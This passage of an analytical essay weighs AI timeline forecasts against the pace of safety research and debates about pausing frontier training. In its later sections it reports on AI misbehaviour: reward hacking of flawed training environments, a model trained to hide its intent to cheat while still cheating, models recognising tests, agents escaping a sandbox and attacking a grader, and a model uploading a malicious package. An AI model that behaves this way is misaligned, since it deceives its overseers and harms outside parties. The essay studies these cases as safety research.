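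Deferring to well-informed people usually improves an individual forecast, but it makes agreement among forecasters less informative. If n forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. The AI Futures Project's authors share a model, a data set and many of their conversations, so their agreement about 2027 is closer to one or two opinions than to six.

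### Who has been right so far

In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it.

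| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
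| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about the first two. His forecast of 6 hours for the third seemed on track, but his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

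The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved Navier-Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In the December 2024 round of Grace's survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on that level until about 2054. The LEAP experts later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

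Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thinks their predictions were only a little too early. Someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That rule is generous, since it allows up to three times the predicted time. In April 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That didn't happen, but the same rule would give him until 2029.

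The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated the pace of progress, though by less than its critics expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, and in August to 70–90%.

Forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was 12 to 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. These errors are small compared with Todd's on mathematics.

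Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to slow halfway back to the old one, and it didn't. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point took the same amount of improvement. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. If a model starts at 2% and its odds of solving a problem rise tenfold each year, it will score 17% after one year, 67% after two and 95% after three. A straight line drawn through the first year's 15-point gain would predict 32% for the second year, which is 35 points too low.

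### Whether those errors should move the date of human-level AI

The misses in Todd's table should move a forecaster's date, but not in proportion to the misses. The three technical ones have much the same cause, the success of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. The benchmarks also measure what machines are best at. A forecaster who was wrong about AI's progress in mathematics might still be right about its progress in running a company or repairing a roof.

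Revenue is better evidence for the wider question, because people pay for AI that is useful to them, whatever it scores on a test. Revenue beat even the forecast in *AI 2027*, which counts against the strongest versions of the argument from slow adoption. But revenue of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and that none has appeared. So the people who extended trends were right about what AI could do, but its effect on the economy has so far been small, as those who compared it with electricity expected.

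How much someone should revise a late date therefore depends on why they chose it. A researcher who said 2047 in 2023 because hard reasoning seemed decades off should now give a much earlier date, since that reason no longer holds. Erdil expected AI to become good at mathematics early, so the same results give him less reason to change his date. Brooks bases his dates on robots' hands, and FrontierMath and Anthropic's revenue provide little information about those.

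### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Patel expected the November conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo to be a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Going by Erdil's own words, the gap between them is slightly wider than in Patel's summary. Erdil gave a probability of 10 to 20% over the next three years, to November 2029. If that probability is spread evenly, the 15% midpoint implies about 11% before 2029, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50%.

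Kokotajlo's reasoning has two stages. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that a company will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 as the alternatives. He then expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, so that the weaknesses of today's AI, such as needing far more data than people do, disappear fairly quickly. Suppose automation has a 75% chance of coming early enough, and the acceleration then has a 70% chance of being large enough. The combined chance is 53%. Someone who accepted the first probability but put the second at 20% would arrive at 15%, in the middle of Erdil's range.

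Erdil says his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo is about that second stage, the software-only singularity. He doubts that better AI can keep producing still better AI for long enough to matter, because research has bottlenecks. He may also expect full automation of research to take longer than Kokotajlo does.

A small disagreement about how much research effort improves AI software can produce a large disagreement about the probability of an explosion. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. In the simplest models, the feedback loop speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Suppose two people each estimate r with a standard deviation of 0.4. A person whose best guess is 1.0 gives the explosion a 50% chance, while one whose best guess is 0.66 gives it 20%. They could differ this much just because one thinks research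 is slightly harder, or slightly more dependent on experiments, than the other does.

The two also disagree about how future AIs that far outnumbered and outthought people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. These disagreements concern how dangerous superintelligence would be, not when it would arrive, which helps explain why the two sound further apart than their dates are.

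Evidence could narrow the gap within a year. By August 2027, the straight-line and compounding forecasts for Anthropic's index will be about nine points apart. If the scores have a typical error of five points, a result that matched the compounding forecast would be about five times as likely under compounding as under straight-line growth. That would raise someone's probability of an explosion from 20% to 56%, if they took nine months of compounding to mean that one was coming. Erdil could reasonably say that it doesn't mean that, because he doubts how far the loop would run more than whether it could start. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so if the year passes without it, he should have less confidence in the model that produced the date.

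They agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that either one makes the situation extraordinary. Both think that society needs a realistic plan for being transformed by AI, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development, so agreeing on the stakes doesn't settle what to do this year.

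## Whether safety work is keeping up

Safety researchers will have much less time if a forecast of 2027 is right than if a forecast of 2040 is. Whether they will have enough in either case depends on how long the work takes, and the best guide to that is how long similar work has taken.

### How long it has taken so far

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published the method in which people compare pairs of video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons. OpenAI got the method working on short pieces of text in 2019 and on summaries in 2020, then used it to train InstructGPT in early 2022. People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was also trained with the method, to the public in November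 2022, five years and five months after the paper.

That figure could mislead in either direction. Part of the five years was spent waiting for language models good enough to be worth steering, so a larger team that started in 2020 might have finished at about the same time, as Hanson would expect. But people remember this method because it worked, and companies had a strong commercial reason to adopt it, since it made chatbots much more useful. A safety method that only makes a product slower or more expensive will probably spread less quickly.

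Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, has taken longer. By 2020 researchers were tracing how small groups of units in image networks recognised things like curves and cars. Anthropic's team later set out to explain whole language models by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into readable text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, which Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

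Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the present. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and they increasingly solve problems without writing down how. These seem like good reasons to change course, but changing also means fewer people are doing the slow work that would matter most if Erdil is right about 2040.

Some safety work is much quicker. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and hundreds of people take part. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to develop an internal method that found jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of those people together. It built an automated system, compared its results with the outsiders', and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

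| Work | Began | In use | Lead time | If begun in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | May 2032 |
| Full account of a network's mechanisms | about 2020 | not yet | over 6 years so far | 2033 or later |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | February 2026 | October 2026 | 7½ months | July 2027 |

Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind for the jailbreak goal, whereas the other two projects began as open research questions. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, only work like the jailbreak search could finish in time. Erdil's dates leave enough time for two consecutive projects, each the length of the first project.

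AI research assistants should speed up safety research too, but the benefit is limited if they speed up everything else equally. If both go twice as fast, a safety programme that would have finished two years too late still finishes one year too late.

Early safety work can also fail to apply to later models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He wrote that studying their alignment (how well their aims matched what people intended) was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Ng and Hanson had been making much the same point for years, although the video-clip method shows that some early work does carry over.

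### Does the training method change the problem?

In 2019 Byrnes argued that a system trained purely by self-supervised learning would pose different and probably easier safety problems than one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning shapes how a system acts on the world, so the system may learn to manipulate whatever supplies the reward. Self-supervised learning only builds a model of the world, and people can decide afterwards how to get answers from it. Reinforcement learning also needs someone to score the answers, which is hardest for the questions people most want answered. Byrnes hoped for an "oracle", a machine that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

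One reader replied that a model trained to predict medical text, if asked for a cure for Alzheimer's, would only repeat what people have said about curing it. The reader argued that finding a new cure takes a search through many possibilities, and that a powerful search may turn up a plan that satisfies the request disastrously. Byrnes answered that searching isn't dangerous in itself, and that a system trained to predict the results of experiments could come to understand biology better than people do. But he then wrote a follow-up about predictions that manipulate the people who read them, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction.

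Byrnes had set aside the case of a system trained mostly by prediction with some reinforcement learning, but that is roughly what the leading companies went on to build and sell, rather than the pure system.

Kaplan worries about what happens as the share of reinforcement learning in training grows. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. If the scoring in one of them is careless, heavy training makes the model better at exploiting it and may teach it to chase scores in general. If each of 3,000 environments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 5%. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

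Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training together. 机器之心 reports their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) as 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

These scores support only half of his case. They suggest that a stronger base model behaves better after similar later training, but they don't compare light and heavy reinforcement learning on the same base model. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

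Stronger pretraining could make models harder to monitor. People who monitor a model rely heavily on its written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that as pretraining loss falls, its models can do a wider range of tasks without writing any. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kaplan accepts the problem but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. He may be right, but better monitors will help little if a model doesn't write its reasoning down.

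### When a penalty teaches a model to keep quiet

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat, for example by bypassing the tests of its code. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Someone who relied on the reasoning to catch cheating would have thought the model was improving.

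The policy gradient explains why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for writing about a shortcut is 0.7. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt, while one that it doesn't mention still earns 1, the highest reward available. Training therefore makes the model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

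It is safer not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for catching shortcuts. Developers then need another way to stop those shortcuts, such as fixing the scoring that rewards them.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. According to Ball's summary of Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. That account is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were told, though his complaint about the sandboxes is fairer.

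*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions another such case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

These agents needed only to be good at one kind of work, have a score to maximize, and run somewhere with weak containment. None of them could do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Running more agents also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If one run in a million ends in an attack on an outsider and companies carry out ten million runs a day, there will be about ten attacks a day, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

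So part of the case for urgency doesn't depend on step 5, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Break-ins are a reason to improve isolation, monitoring and security now, most of which can be done quickly. They are a weaker reason to start a ten-year programme on controlling superintelligence, and the case for that programme still depends on the argument about dates.

### Pauses and proposed limits

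Pachocki wants several companies to promise not to train models past a shared limit, based on loss and other measurements, until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is useful for this because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, and is available before the reinforcement learning stage. It may also help researchers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

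It is also better than the measure lawmakers have been using. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assumed progress would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25.

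Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Companies could also respond to the limit by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that laboratories could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, so progress would jump when the limit rose.

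A company could also make its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would assign almost no probability to any token with a z in it. If those tokens make up 0.15% of the test text and each adds 20 to the total, the average loss rises by

0.0015 × 20 = 0.03

That is about the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger model that OpenAI hasn't released. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse.

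Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a score for the finished model such as the ECI, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could look worse on the ECI only by selling a worse product or lying. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could catch the lie, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to having such evaluators. These measures are better but less precise. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR read the index, and enforcing a limit requires knowing whether a model exceeds it. Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would still be worth having as part of a larger scheme.

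Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, confirmed on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

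Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this wait absurdly short. He supposes that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The rule would then add 84 days in total, less than half the time Anthropic needed for its jailbreak project. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first small step. It may be most useful as a test of whether a company can keep such a promise when a rival is ahead.

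Christiano, as Mowshowitz summarises his view, wants companies to stop improving the algorithms behind frontier AI now, and to work on security and alignment until both are ready for the next stage. He thinks it is safer to pause before the most dangerous systems exist than to build one and try to keep it secure. Even if a company held back an extremely powerful system for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. He also doubts that today's risk assessments would reveal a serious problem in time.

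### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI does harm even if nothing goes wrong, because it postpones the benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, delaying all of its benefits by six weeks would lead to about 350,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 23,000.

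If Ng's odds of 1 in 10 million are right, a six-week delay could not prevent more deaths than it causes, since removing the whole risk would save an expected 800 lives. Christiano thinks the risk of losing control within a year is nearer 10% than 1%, and at those odds a very small improvement in safety would justify the delay. But if security or alignment did not improve during the six weeks, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.

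A delay by one company is less useful when it has close rivals. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

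Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so a lead of months can't be enough and the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China the offer is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan depends heavily on whether China would believe the signal, which nobody has tested.

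Better security is useful whether the plan is to keep a lead over China or to pause development. A lead is of little use if somebody can steal the model weights, and a pause is hard to sustain for the same reason. This makes better security an unusually safe choice for people who disagree about AI timelines.

Another argument for carrying on is that current models already behave well. In Anthropic's audit, the strongest of the four models scored lowest for misaligned behaviour. Most people who use these models never see anything like the July break-in. If today's methods keep working as models improve, a long pause would do very little to improve safety.

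Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it sounds when developers run a model so often. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate q could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

q ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion runs would produce 300,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, and the strongest Claude model is the one most likely to recognise when it is being tested.
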